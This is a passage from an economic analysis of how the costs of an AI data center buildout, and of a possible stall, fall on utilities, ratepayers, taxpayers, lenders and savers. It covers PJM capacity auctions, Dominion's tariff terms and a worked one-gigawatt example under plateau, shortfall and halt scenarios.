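AEP's agreement with Amazon for a 960-megawatt nuclear plant in Indiana is safer for other customers. If the companies go ahead, Amazon will buy the power under a long-term contract that covers the cost of building and running the plant, according to Walton (2026) in *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy*. Other customers would bear little of that cost, provided the contract lasts long enough and Amazon can pay. AEP also plans a $4 billion fuel cell plant for Google, according to Patel (2026)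 in *AEP Plans $4 Billion Fuel Cell Power Plant for Google*. Who bears the risk there would likewise depend on the length of the contract and Google's ability to pay.

### Why utilities accept high forecasts

A utility usually passes on the cost of fuel and purchased power without a profit, but it earns a return on what it builds. Ben Hertz-Shargel of the research firm Wood Mackenzie said on a podcast by Resources for the Future, a research institute, that utilities earn more when they build more, and that ratepayers cover the cost. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a regulated firm will tend to overinvest if its allowed return is higher than its cost of capital.

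For example, suppose shareholders fund half of a $1 billion plant. They would have accepted 8%, but the commission allows 9.5%. The extra 1.5% is worth $7.5 million in the first year and about $54 million over 25 years, in today's money. If the commission refused to let the utility recover any of the plant's cost, shareholders would lose $1 billion. Building therefore pays on average only if the chance of that refusal is below:

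G / (G + L) = 54 / (54 + 1,000) ≈ 5%

Here G is the gain and L the loss. So the incentive to overbuild is strong only where a utility is nearly certain to recover its costs. Advance approval, generous abandonment rules and minimum payments from data centers all make recovery more certain. Minimum payments also reduce what other customers could lose, but advance approval and generous abandonment rules leave those customers with more of the risk.

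AEP raised its investment plan by 30% in October 2026. Its contracted large loads had jumped 22% to 84 gigawatts, mainly because of a 10.4-gigawatt data center that SB Energy is developing in Ohio (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). AEP had already secured 13 gigawatts of gas turbines. Its chief executive, Bill Fehrman, called turbines a scarce resource that would become more valuable (Howland, 2026, *AEP secures 13 GW of gas turbines*). Turbines bought early could be resold in a shortage, but a stall would lower their price.

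Signed contracts are better evidence of demand than requests. AEP Ohio's queue of about 30 gigawatts shrank to 5,642 megawatts of signed agreements under its new tariff, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*. A utility that built for the whole queue would have built more than five times the capacity under contract. Contracts don't remove the risk, though, and planned projects also face political risk. The analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned data centers, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk after the November midterm elections, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026).

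### Do data centers raise household bills?

Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School argue in *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) that households are already paying for technology companies' power. They reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings and were skeptical of utilities' claims to have kept data center costs separate. They say utilities compete for data centers with discounted special contracts, whose terms are often secret, and recover the difference from customers who can't go elsewhere. Under the formulas for sharing transmission costs, households also pay for lines that data centers need.

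Consumer groups make similar arguments. In *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?*, a Union of Concerned Scientists post, Jacobs (2026) describes billions of dollars of planned transmission equipment whose only use is to connect data centers, and calls the protections adopted so far half-measures. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), the state's consumer advocate, told FERC that even the agreements it recently approved to secure data centers' transmission payments shift substantial costs and risks to existing customers.

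Utilities reply that large, steady users help pay for a grid that already exists. AEP estimated that its contracted large loads would contribute up to $16 billion toward fixed costs, according to Utility Dive. Beer and colleagues, of E3, reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the review and read it before publication. Responding to Martin and Peskoe, Beer and colleagues argue that regulators see the confidential contracts even if the public doesn't. They also argue that building for demand that never arrives is an ordinary forecasting risk, which tariffs can now limit. Regulators' access is a safeguard, but it doesn't let consumer advocates test the terms.

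The studies in the E3 review are weaker evidence about a stall than about the past:

| Evidence | Finding | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| E3, four Amazon sites | Average surplus of $3.4 million per site | Amazon paid for the study |
| E3, for Virginia's legislature | No significant cost shift so far | Rapid growth could cause one before rates catch up |
| Bates White and Berkeley Lab, state comparisons | Prices often rose least where demand grew most | Correlation only; PJM was an exception in Berkeley Lab's data |
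| Georgia Tech, county comparison | Residential prices up 3.6% in some counties after a data center opened | Median data center was only 10 megawatts |

The state comparisons may also reverse cause and effect, since companies prefer to build data centers where power is cheap. The Georgia Tech researchers compared prices three years before and after a data center opened, and found significant increases only in counties that share a utility with few neighbors. None of the four studies measured what happens to bills when a large data center closes early.

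Whether a new data center can lower bills depends first on what it costs to serve. If a system costs $560 million a year and sells 7 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 8 cents. Adding a billion kilowatt-hours for $60 million lowers the average to 7.75 cents, but if the extra power costs $120 million, the average rises to 8.5 cents. So data centers are most likely to lower bills, as utilities claim, where the grid has spare capacity, and to raise them, as critics claim, where the utility must build expensive new plants and lines. Households can still avoid the increase if the data center pays all the extra cost. The California State Assembly's *AI's Energy Impacts* (2026) concludes that bills fall only when new loads cover their full marginal and long-term costs.

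The customer also has to stay. In E3's model of a 100-megawatt Dominion customer, the gain from an on-time opening was $37 million. Using the same formula as before, other customers come out ahead on average only if the share of data centers that fail stays below these levels:

| What Dominion collects from a failed project | Cost to the system, $ million | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|
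| Exit fee and collateral | 57 | 39% |
| Exit fee only | 200 | 16% |
| Collateral after the 70% credit discount only | 372 | 9% |

In an ordinary year, the share of a utility's projects that fail might stay well below the break-even rate of 16%. In a stall, many projects would fail for the same reason, which would raise the failure rate. More of the customers would also be unable to pay their exit fees, which would lower the break-even rate.

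## Add the costs spread over a region's power users, taxpayers and savers

A utility can recover stranded costs only from its own customers. People whose utility has never dealt with a data center still bear other costs of the buildout through the regional power market, taxes and their savings.

### How a forecast becomes a price

In much of PJM's region, which runs from New Jersey to Illinois and includes Washington, DC, utilities no longer own power plants. PJM therefore holds a capacity auction, which pays plants to be available in a future year.

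*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator, describes how the market works. PJM forecasts each zone's peak demand, and utilities submit additions for large new customers, which is how most future data centers enter the forecast. PJM then adds a reserve, so that supply should fall short on only about one day in ten years. Under a set formula, PJM will pay the maximum price if supply is 99% of the requirement, half the maximum at 101.5%, and nothing at 106%. Every plant whose offer PJM accepts receives the same price.

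The price therefore falls from its maximum to zero over a narrow range. Suppose plants offer 156,000 megawatts, the maximum price is $325 per megawatt-day, and utilities add 5,000 megawatts of data center demand to the forecast.

| | Without the data centers | With them in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 150,000 MW | 155,000 MW |
| Supply as a share of the requirement | 104% | 100.6% |
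| Price per megawatt-day | $72 | $218 |
| Yearly cost | $4.1 billion | $12.4 billion |

A 3% rise in forecast demand triples the cost to $12.4 billion. If the data centers open, they pay about $0.4 billion of that, and everyone else pays $7.9 billion more than they would have without the rise. If the data centers never open, everyone else pays the full $12.4 billion.

Most of this money goes to plants that already exist. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that only 7% of a projected $163 billion in payments through 2033 would support new supply. A stall wouldn't strand the rest, because the owners of existing plants would already have it.

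### What data centers have added to PJM's prices

PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year ending May 2025 to $269.92 for the next year, and it has hit a regulated cap in every auction since. In July 2026, PJM bought capacity for the year starting June 2028 at the $325 cap. The total came to $16.4 billion, and PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement, according to its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Customers will pay less than that total because some suppliers own plants or have separate contracts.

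Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the July total to data centers (Howland 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion to them, according to the trade site btw.media.

The monitor gets these numbers by comparing the actual results with what the auctions would have produced without data center demand. That demand includes data centers already running, which pay part of the cost themselves, so the estimate overstates what other customers pay for projects that may never open. The price cap lowers the estimate, because once the price reaches the cap, more data centers can't raise it, although they can deepen the shortage.

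Other analysts put more weight on PJM's own decisions. Synapse Energy Economics' *Drivers of PJM’s Capacity Market Price Surge and the DC Impact* (2025), a study for Washington's consumer advocate, points to a new method of rating each plant's reliability, which reduced the supply PJM counted. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, estimate that errors in PJM's reliability model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own version of the model. These explanations are compatible with the monitor's. When supply is tight, either removing plants or adding demand can cause most of the same price rise, so the separate estimates can add up to more than the total increase.

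The forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Lahvis and colleagues report that in summer 2025 none of the large new loads forecast for three PJM zones appeared, while demand was 14% above forecast in the zone around Chicago and 12% above in Dominion's territory.

If AI demand stalled now, the prices PJM has already set would still apply until May 2029. At face value, about $41 billion is still to be paid at those prices. Later auctions would probably be cheaper, and power plant owners would lose the income. But the rules that cap the price also set a floor of about $175, and FERC has extended the cap and the floor through the year starting June 2029, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). At the floor, the July quantity would cost $8.8 billion, four times what PJM's customers paid for the year to May 2025.

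### Who buys the missing capacity

High prices have brought few new plants. The July auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded generation. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) uses Texas data to model one reason. Each new plant lowers the price that every plant earns, so an investor who owns several may stop building while demand is still growing. Doubt about whether the data centers will arrive makes investors even more cautious.

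PJM's solution is to offer new plants a fixed price for up to 15 years, in a one-time purchase called the Reliability Backstop Procurement. The long contract shifts the risk of a stall from the plant's investors to whoever must keep paying. In January 2026 the White House and the governors of all 13 states asked PJM to charge data centers that had neither secured new supply nor agreed to have their power cut in a shortage.

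The July version of the plan set an average price limit of $555 per megawatt-day, according to the American Public Power Association. Buying the whole shortfall at that price would cost:

6,831 × $555 × 365 = $1.38 billion a year

That comes to $20.8 billion over 15 years, before subtracting what the capacity would be worth in the ordinary auctions. Under the plan in PJM's board decision, *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), each zone's share of the cost depended on its forecast growth and stayed fixed for 15 years. A zone whose forecast data centers never came would have kept paying that share. If a state didn't assign the cost to data centers, PJM could have spread it over all the zone's power suppliers.

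Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts and Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal* reports that FERC accepted this plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months over the division of costs, the collateral and the terms for leaving. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) reports that PJM filed an amended version on October 29 that would charge the large users behind the shortfall, and that it hopes to begin buying on March 1, 2027. FERC must approve the amended plan too. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) supports this approach and would let large users build, bring or buy their own capacity.

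PJM also wanted the right to cut power first to new data centers that hadn't brought new supply. FERC rejected most of that proposal because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). For now, a data center can still draw on the region's shared power supply without adding to it.

Much of the shortage may have disappeared. Utilities have cut their forecasts of large new loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If PJM had bought the full amount in the autumn, as planned, customers could have paid for up to 6,200 megawatts that utilities no longer expected to need. The lower forecast probably would not have changed July's price, because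 PJM would still have been slightly short.

### Lines that cross state borders

PJM also shares the cost of new transmission lines. For the largest lines, it spreads half the cost over all zones according to their peak demand, and divides the other half according to which zones' power flows use the line:

Zone's share = ½ × (its share of regional peak demand) + ½ × (its share of the line's use)

New Jersey has 10–12% of PJM's peak demand. If a $1 billion line were built for data centers in Virginia, and New Jersey accounted for 10% of PJM's peak and 5% of the line's use, its customers would owe 7.5% of the cost, or $75 million, plus a return to the line's owner, over several decades. If the data centers never opened, Virginia's share of the peak would be smaller than forecast, so New Jersey and the other zones would pay slightly more of the half of the cost that is divided by peak demand.

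In July 2026 FERC accepted PJM's division of costs for its latest group of projects (FERC, 2026). That month, consumer advocates from five states objected that a separate FERC order on large loads does not address who pays for upgrades to the wider network, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). PJM's capacity proposals would not solve that problem, since a data center could buy its own power plant and still leave other states paying for the lines.

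### Public money already given and public money at risk

States have already given up a lot of tax revenue. More than 30 of them exempt data center equipment from sales tax. In April 2025 Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, counted at least ten states that each lost more than $100 million a year. Texas had raised its estimate of the revenue it would lose in 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years.

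Exempting $30 billion of servers, enough for one gigawatt, from a 6% sales tax would save their owner $1.8 billion, and the owner would save again each time it replaced them. A stall wouldn't return the lost tax, but it would reduce further losses because companies would buy fewer servers. Local governments that do tax data centers would lose revenue in a stall. Loudoun County, Virginia, raises a large part of its revenue from taxing computer equipment, which loses value quickly, so that revenue would fall if companies stopped replacing the equipment.

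The federal government shares losses through the corporate income tax. A law passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of servers in the first year. At the 21% tax rate, a profitable company that buys $30 billion of servers pays $6.3 billion less tax that year. Tax on the servers' income repays the Treasury if they earn enough, but not if they sit idle. Slower deductions would leave the government with the same share of the loss, but later. A neocloud with no profits can't use the deduction until it has some.

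| Public support | Cost if demand grows as planned | Further cost in a stall |
|---|---|---|
| State sales tax exemption | Tax lost on every purchase | None, and future losses shrink |
| Local property tax breaks | Tax lost while the break lasts | Revenue from taxed sites also falls |
| First-year federal deduction | Mostly a delay in tax | Tax the Treasury never collects |
| Federal energy loans and guarantees | Little or none | Debt that the borrower can't repay |
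| Federal guarantee of data center debt, if granted | Little or none | Up to the amount guaranteed |

Federal energy loans are exposed to AI demand mainly through power companies. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent Constellation, a power producer, $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power for 20 years. Constellation owes the money even if Microsoft needs less computing, so taxpayers lose only if Constellation can't repay. A month earlier the department guaranteed $1.6 billion of debt for AEP's transmission business, whose customers repay it through their bills. Those customers would therefore bear losses before taxpayers do, although the guarantee also lowers the interest they pay.

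### The argument over a federal backstop

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for financing AI chips, which would leave taxpayers with the loss if the borrower defaulted. She soon said that OpenAI wasn't seeking one and that the word had muddied the point. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and argued that other labs would replace any that failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company didn't want government guarantees for its data centers.

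Critics pointed to a letter OpenAI had sent the White House the previous month. In it, OpenAI asked for a manufacturing tax credit to cover AI data centers, and for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers in the industry's supply chain. Altman distinguished support for building chip factories in the United States from support for OpenAI. If the government guaranteed a chip factory's loans, the borrower at risk of default would be the factory's owner rather than OpenAI, but taxpayers would still be exposed to a fall in AI demand.

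Since then, the administration's main public effort on data center costs has been to make the companies pay for their own power, through the January principles and a Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March. Nvidia, rather than the government, provided the guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus.

Problems in the power system could still bring back pressure for public support. Heatmap's *A Backup Plan for the AI Boom*, an opinion article based on work for the Center for Public Enterprise, argues that after a crash governments should buy stranded grid connections, find new industrial users for them and support unfinished energy projects. That would move some stranded costs from ratepayers to taxpayers. It concedes that new users might pay much less than the technology companies did, leaving the public to cover the difference.

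### Savers who chose the risk and savers who did not

Someone who buys CoreWeave's shares or bonds accepts a risk, expects a return for it and can usually sell. A New Jersey household that pays for power capacity can't opt out and gets no share of the profit if AI succeeds. Many savers have some choice, such as a worker whose employer enrolls them in an index fund. They can choose something else, but probably never decided to invest in AI.

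The exposure is large. In October 2025 the Bank of England noted that the five biggest companies made up close to 30% of the S&P 500, the main US share index, which was the highest share in 50 years. JPMorgan estimated that month that AI-linked companies had issued about $1.2 trillion of investment-grade bonds, 14% of the index it tracks. In December the Bank of England reported industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending would exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half funded by outside money, mainly debt.

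Suppose a saver has $60,000 in an S&P 500 fund and $40,000 in an investment-grade bond fund with those proportions. If the five companies' shares halved and the AI-linked bonds lost a tenth of their value, the saver would lose $9,000 on the shares and $560 on the bonds. Not all five companies depend on AI, and other shares would probably fall too. But an ordinary index investor is exposed mainly to share prices. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost US households more than $20 trillion.

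Insurers and pension funds hold more of the debt, and they have promised fixed payments to policyholders and retirees. An insurer might have $100 of assets, including $10 of data center debt, and owe its policyholders $92. If the debt lost 30% of its value, the insurer would lose $3, more than a third of the $8 that protects its policyholders. An 80% loss would wipe out the $8. Losses beyond that would fall on policyholders and on state guaranty associations, which usually cover annuities up to $250,000. The associations charge surviving insurers, and many states let those insurers deduct part of the charge from their taxes.

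A shortfall in a company's traditional pension falls first on the employer, and then on a federal insurer if the employer fails. State and local pensions have no such insurer, and taxpayers usually have to contribute more. Residents can therefore end up paying for an investment that a pension board made for public employees.

### Would a sharp fall force a rescue?

The size of the losses doesn't determine whether the government rescues companies. The dot-com crash wiped out trillions of dollars of share value, but the government let the technology companies fail. Shareholders who haven't borrowed to invest can absorb a loss without defaulting on anyone.

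Governments have been most likely to step in when institutions needed cash within days. The Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in September 2008 because its trading partners were demanding collateral and the return of their cash, not because of its ordinary life insurance business. Much data center debt belongs to insurers, pension funds and private funds whose investors can't all withdraw at once, so they could take losses over several years without a run. The main risk is that banks that lend to those funds could demand repayment when the data center debt loses value.

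Sacks argues that other labs would take over from a failed one. That is persuasive if a single lab mismanages its finances, but not in an industry-wide stall, when the possible successors would be losing money too. Federal authorities have also intervened without a banking collapse. In 2020 the Federal Reserve bought corporate bonds to calm the market, and in August 2025 the federal government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, which it considered strategically important. A future government could make the same case for a leading AI lab, and could keep the lab running while its shareholders lost everything.

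A forced rescue of the labs therefore looks unlikely, and a voluntary one is harder to rule out. Even the possibility affects borrowing costs. The extra interest a lender needs is roughly:

Extra interest = chance of default × share of the loan lost × (1 − chance of a rescue)

If a loan has a 5% yearly chance of default and the lender would lose 60% in a default, the lender needs an extra 3 percentage points of interest to cover its expected loss. If it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the government would repay it in full, it needs only 2. On a $10 billion loan, the borrower would save $100 million a year for as long as lenders believed this, even if no official had promised anything.

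## Worked example: a one-gigawatt site under three stalls

The site is fictional, but its prices and contract terms are close to real ones. An AI lab rents all of the site's computing capacity from an operator that owns the chips and buildings. The operator buys power from a utility that built a gas plant and power lines to serve the site. The operator is a special-purpose company with no other income, which makes the losses easier to trace. It raised $25 billion from its owners and borrowed $25 billion against the chips, and it repays $5 billion of the loan each year.

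| Input | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $35 billion, lasting 5 years |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical gear | $15 billion, lasting 20 years |
| The utility's gas plant | $3 billion, lasting 35 years |
| Local lines and substations | $0.5 billion, lasting 35 years |
| The lab's payments | $12 billion a year for 5 years, whether or not it uses the site |
| The operator's power contract | 14 years, with minimums of 85% for wires and 60% for generation |

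### Checking the inputs

The operator's $50 billion matches the top of the range that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given for a gigawatt, according to the sponsored article in The Information. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimates that a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips costs up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Foxconn's estimate includes $32 billion for 3,557 server racks at about $9.1 million each, which leaves about $15 billion for everything else. The example's building price is therefore about right and its chip price slightly high, but the chip price has little effect on the results because the losses below come from unused or unpaid computing contracts. The five-year chip life is the midpoint of the usual four-to-six-year range.

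At the ratio Epoch AI uses, cooling and other overheads would raise the site's draw to about 1,140 megawatts. The plant and lines then cost $3.1 billion per gigawatt drawn, near the top of the $2.2–3.2 billion range that the consultancy McKinsey assumes, according to *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025), a research note from the bank MUFG. The plant alone costs $2.6 million per megawatt, within the $1–3 million range for new coal, gas and hydro plants in *The Potential Costs of AI & Data Centers* (Cappers, 2026), a presentation to Montana legislators.

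The $0.5 billion for lines is the least certain input. Cappers puts new transmission lines at nearly $1 million a mile, so most of that money would have to go to substations and other equipment. But Bertolacini and colleagues count $114 million of transmission for a 100-megawatt data center, which would be well over $1 billion for one gigawatt, though their figure includes long-distance lines. The estimate can stay at $0.5 billion because doubling it would not change any of the conclusions.

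Two interviews support the lab's $12 billion a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a gigawatt costs on the order of $10–15 billion a year. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an interview from August, gave the same range and said that prices had begun to rise. The operator's own costs are close to the rent. Using Epoch AI's yearly cost factors for servers and buildings:

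0.24 × $35 billion + 0.13 × $15 billion = $10.4 billion

The $1.3 billion annual power bill in Foxconn's estimate brings the total to $11.7 billion, so the operator has almost no margin beyond the return its investors require.

The power terms are those of Dominion's GS-5 tariff, which the Virginia State Corporation Commission (2025) approved. With an allowed return of 8%, the plant costs this much in year 4:

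$86 million depreciation + 8% × $2,743 million = $305 million

In years 4 and 5, the plant costs about $300 million a year and the lines about $50 million, which together make up the site's full demand charge of $350 million a year. The example leaves out energy charges, which fall when the site uses less power. These demand charges may be too low. The 14 years of minimum payments based on them are worth $1.8 billion in today's money, while Bertolacini and colleagues' figure for a 100-megawatt site would be about $2.5 billion when scaled up to one gigawatt. Real tariffs also charge for a share of the existing grid.

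### Case A: a plateau

The lab stays solvent, but it uses only 60% of the site in years 4 and 5 because serving its users takes up only part of the capacity that training no longer needs.

40% × $12 billion × 2 years = $9.6 billion paid for nothing

Each megawatt of servers the lab uses now costs it $20 million instead of $12 million. The lab could probably afford that, since Dylan Patel said Anthropic's revenue had been as high as $50 million per megawatt. But that figure comes from a period when computing was scarce, and the revenue also has to pay for staff and research.

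If the lab resold the idle capacity at 30% of the contract price, as in the earlier example, it would recover $2.9 billion and lose $6.7 billion. It could also give the chips to its researchers, as Amodei said happens when a lab overestimates demand, but in a plateau the extra research would be worth less than the lab had planned on.

The power bill falls less than the site's use does. If the operator switches off the idle halls, the site draws 60% of its contracted power and pays:

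- Generation: 60% × $300 million = $180 million
- Wires: 85% × $50 million = $42.5 million

The total is $222.5 million a year, $127.5 million less than at full use. Over two years the utility is short by $255 million, nearly all of it for the plant, because the 60% minimum leaves the other 40% uncovered. The operator gains the same $255 million because the lab still pays full rent.

Dominion sells about 100 million megawatt-hours a year in Virginia. If a utility of that size spread $127.5 million across all its sales, a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $1.27 more each month. The utility could offset part of this by selling the spare 456 megawatts in PJM's capacity auction. That would bring in $54 million a year at the current cap of $325 per megawatt-day, or $29 million at the floor of about $175.

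### Case B: a demand shortfall

Customers spend less on AI than the lab planned, and the lab fails at the end of year 3. A small shortfall could be enough. Amodei said a lab that bought $1 trillion of computing a year would go bankrupt if its revenue came to $800 billion.

The operator finds new tenants for half the site at half the old price, and the rest goes dark.

| Years 4 and 5 | $ billion |
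|---|---|
| Rent the lab had promised | 24.0 |
| Rent from new tenants: 50% × 50% × $24 billion | 6.0 |
| Lost rent | 18.0 |

Half price is a pessimistic assumption if only this lab fails. Dylan Patel said that almost anyone can now make money on computing that costs $10–15 million per megawatt by running a free Chinese model and selling access to it. New tenants would therefore fill the site at close to the old price, unless the price of AI services had also fallen, as it would in an industry-wide shortfall.

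The site now draws only half its contracted power, so the minimum charges for both generation and wires apply. The operator pays the same $222.5 million a year as in Case A, or $445 million over the two years, and $95 million of that is for power it does not draw. The utility is again $255 million short.

The operator still owes its lenders $10 billion at the end of year 3. Leaving out interest and other running costs, the new tenants' $6.0 billion, less about $0.4 billion for power, leaves $5.6 billion for the lenders, who lose $4.4 billion. With no stall, the owners would have received:

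$24.0 billion rent − $0.7 billion power − $10.0 billion debt = $13.3 billion

They get nothing. If the operator were a hyperscaler with other income, its shareholders would bear the lenders' $4.4 billion too.

The operator can also claim the $18 billion from the bankrupt lab. If unsecured creditors recovered 30 cents on the dollar, the operator would get $5.4 billion, enough to repay its lenders in full and leave about $1 billion for its owners. That would leave less for the lab's other creditors. The totals below assume no recovery, because a lab that had signed many such contracts might have little left to pay its creditors.

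### Case C: a six-month halt

Training stops for six months in year 4, while existing models stay in service. Half the site had been used for training and half for serving users, as in Amodei's simplified model of a lab's finances.

50% × $12 billion × 0.5 years = $3 billion

The lab pays for the idle half. If it had unmet demand from users, it could switch some of the idle chips to inference and lose less. But labs have been moving computing from inference to research, according to the same interview with Dylan Patel. If 70% of the site had been used for training, the halt would cost $4.2 billion. A contract that excused payment during a government order would move the whole loss to the operator, and perhaps through it to the lenders.

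The stall barely affects the utility. Over six months, the utility collects $111 million in minimum payments, $64 million less than its full demand charge of $175 million.

### Losses by party

The table counts losses from the start of the stall to the end of year 5, compared with a site that ran at full capacity.

| $ billion | A: plateau | B: demand shortfall | C: halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab | 9.6 | Its shareholders' stake, not counted | 3.0 |
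| Operator's owners | Gain of 0.3 | 13.3 | Gain of 0.1 |
| Operator's lenders | 0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Utility, then its other customers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 9.6 | 18.0 | 3.0 |

The lab bears 100% of the total loss in the plateau and the halt. In the demand shortfall, the owners bear 74%, the lenders 25% and the utility side 1.4%. The minimum charges mainly determine how much of a fairly small power bill moves from the operator to the utility, and they have almost no effect on the rent, which makes up most of the money at stake.

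The figures are before tax. At the 21% federal rate, the Treasury would bear up to $3.8 billion of the $18 billion if the losing companies had other profits to set the losses against.

The table stops at year 5 because the lab's contract ends then and the chips are due for replacement. The buildings have 15 years left, and if the operator spreads their cost evenly, it still has $11.25 billion to recover, even without a stall. To earn that back, it needs a customer whose contract justifies spending about $35 billion more on chips, and after Case A or B it might not find one. If it doesn't, the owners' loss in Case B could nearly double, and in Case A they would lose heavily instead of making the small gain shown in the table.

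### What the power contract leaves

The power contract lasts nine years longer than the lab's, but it also ends before the plant is paid off.

$3 billion × 21/35 = $1.8 billion

In all three cases, $1.8 billion of the plant's cost is still on the utility's books after year 14, worth about $0.6 billion today, discounted at 8%. Another $0.3 billion would remain on the lines if the utility had paid for them. In August 2026, Virginia's regulators ordered Dominion to develop a policy that would assign the cost of transmission lines directly to the data centers that connect to them, according to News From The States' *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026). Under such a policy, the operator would pay more of the cost of the lines, but the $1.8 billion for the plant would not change.

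In year 15 the plant costs $230 million, of which $86 million is depreciation and $144 million is return. Under the Virginia order, a customer that stays after its contract ends still owes the minimum charges, so the site would pay at least $138 million of that if it stayed. The exit fee applies only during the contract, so an operator that no longer needed the power could leave in year 15 at no cost. Other customers could then have to pay the whole $230 million, less whatever new users paid.

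If half the site stayed unused from year 4 to year 14, the minimums would also leave the utility $1.3 billion short over those 11 years. If the operator gave notice at the start of year 4 that it would take its free 20% capacity reduction, the reduction would apply from year 7 and raise the shortfall to $1.5 billion. With the remaining balance on the plant added, the utility and its other customers would be exposed to $3.3 billion, about 13 times the loss in the table.

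The example also assumes that the operator pays Dominion's regular rate for generation. Virginia lets some large customers pay wholesale market prices instead. The commission noted that these customers would contribute less than their share if market prices stayed well below the regular rate for a long time. A stall that cut demand for power could keep market prices that low.

### Which input matters most

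Three inputs are especially uncertain: the price new tenants pay, the collateral behind the power contract, and other users' demand for the plant's power.

The relet price drives the loss in Case B:

Lost rent = $24 billion × (1 − share of site relet × relet price as a share of the old price)

With half the site relet, the loss is $21 billion at a quarter of the old price and $12 billion at the full old price. A higher price benefits the lenders first. The owners recover nothing until the relet price reaches about 87% of the old one, because all revenue below that level goes to power and debt. Finding more tenants would help as much as a higher price, since filling the whole site at half the old price would also bring the loss to $12 billion.

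Collateral matters only if the operator stops paying for power. Suppose it runs out of money and closes the site at the end of year 3. It owes an exit fee of $2.2 billion, the minimum charges for the remaining 11 years, but can't pay it. Its collateral started at $1.7 billion and has shrunk to $1.3 billion under GS-5's yearly releases. The utility still has to recover $3.2 billion in plant and line costs, and the collateral reduces that to $1.9 billion. If the operator had qualified for the full 70% credit discount, only $0.4 billion of collateral would be left, and $2.8 billion would be unrecovered.

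How much of the plant's remaining cost becomes a loss depends on other demand for its power. After year 14, the loss ranges from zero, if new users cover the full cost, to $1.8 billion, if nobody wants the power.

| Input | Worst outcome | Best outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relet price: 25% to 100% of the old price | $21.0 billion of lost rent | $12.0 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Other power demand after year 14: none to enough to pay for the whole plant | $1.8 billion unpaid | 0 | $1.8 billion |
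| Collateral if the operator defaults after year 3: discounted to full | $2.8 billion unpaid | $1.9 billion | $0.9 billion |

The relet price affects the result far more than any other input, and it determines how much the lenders lose. What households pay depends more on other demand for power than on anything in the contract. If the operator closed in year 3 and other users soon took over the plant and lines at full cost, the utility would hardly need the collateral. If no one took them over, even full collateral would leave $1.9 billion unpaid.

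The relet price and power demand would probably fall together in places where data centers are the main source of new demand. Bertolacini and colleagues report that the Electric Power Research Institute expects data centers to use 39–59% of Virginia's electricity by 2030, compared with 9–17% nationally. A Virginia utility with a spare plant would therefore be looking for buyers mostly among companies in the same slump. In much of the rest of the country, factories, electric cars and heating could absorb more of the power, and they would have the 14 years of the contract to grow. That growth is uncertain too. In one national laboratory scenario, electricity supplies 60% of the energy used by cars and other light vehicles by 2050, up from 1% in 2024, but the scenario assumes that federal clean-energy tax credits last until their original end date.

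## Check the result against past overbuilding in gas, power and telecoms

The worked example assumes that a company pays what its contract requires until it runs out of money. In the 1980s, American gas pipeline companies had contracts much like an AI lab's, and most of the companies stopped paying while still solvent. Unneeded power plants and fiber networks add evidence about what happens with and without captive customers.

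### Gas: $44 billion of claims, settled for $8.6 billion

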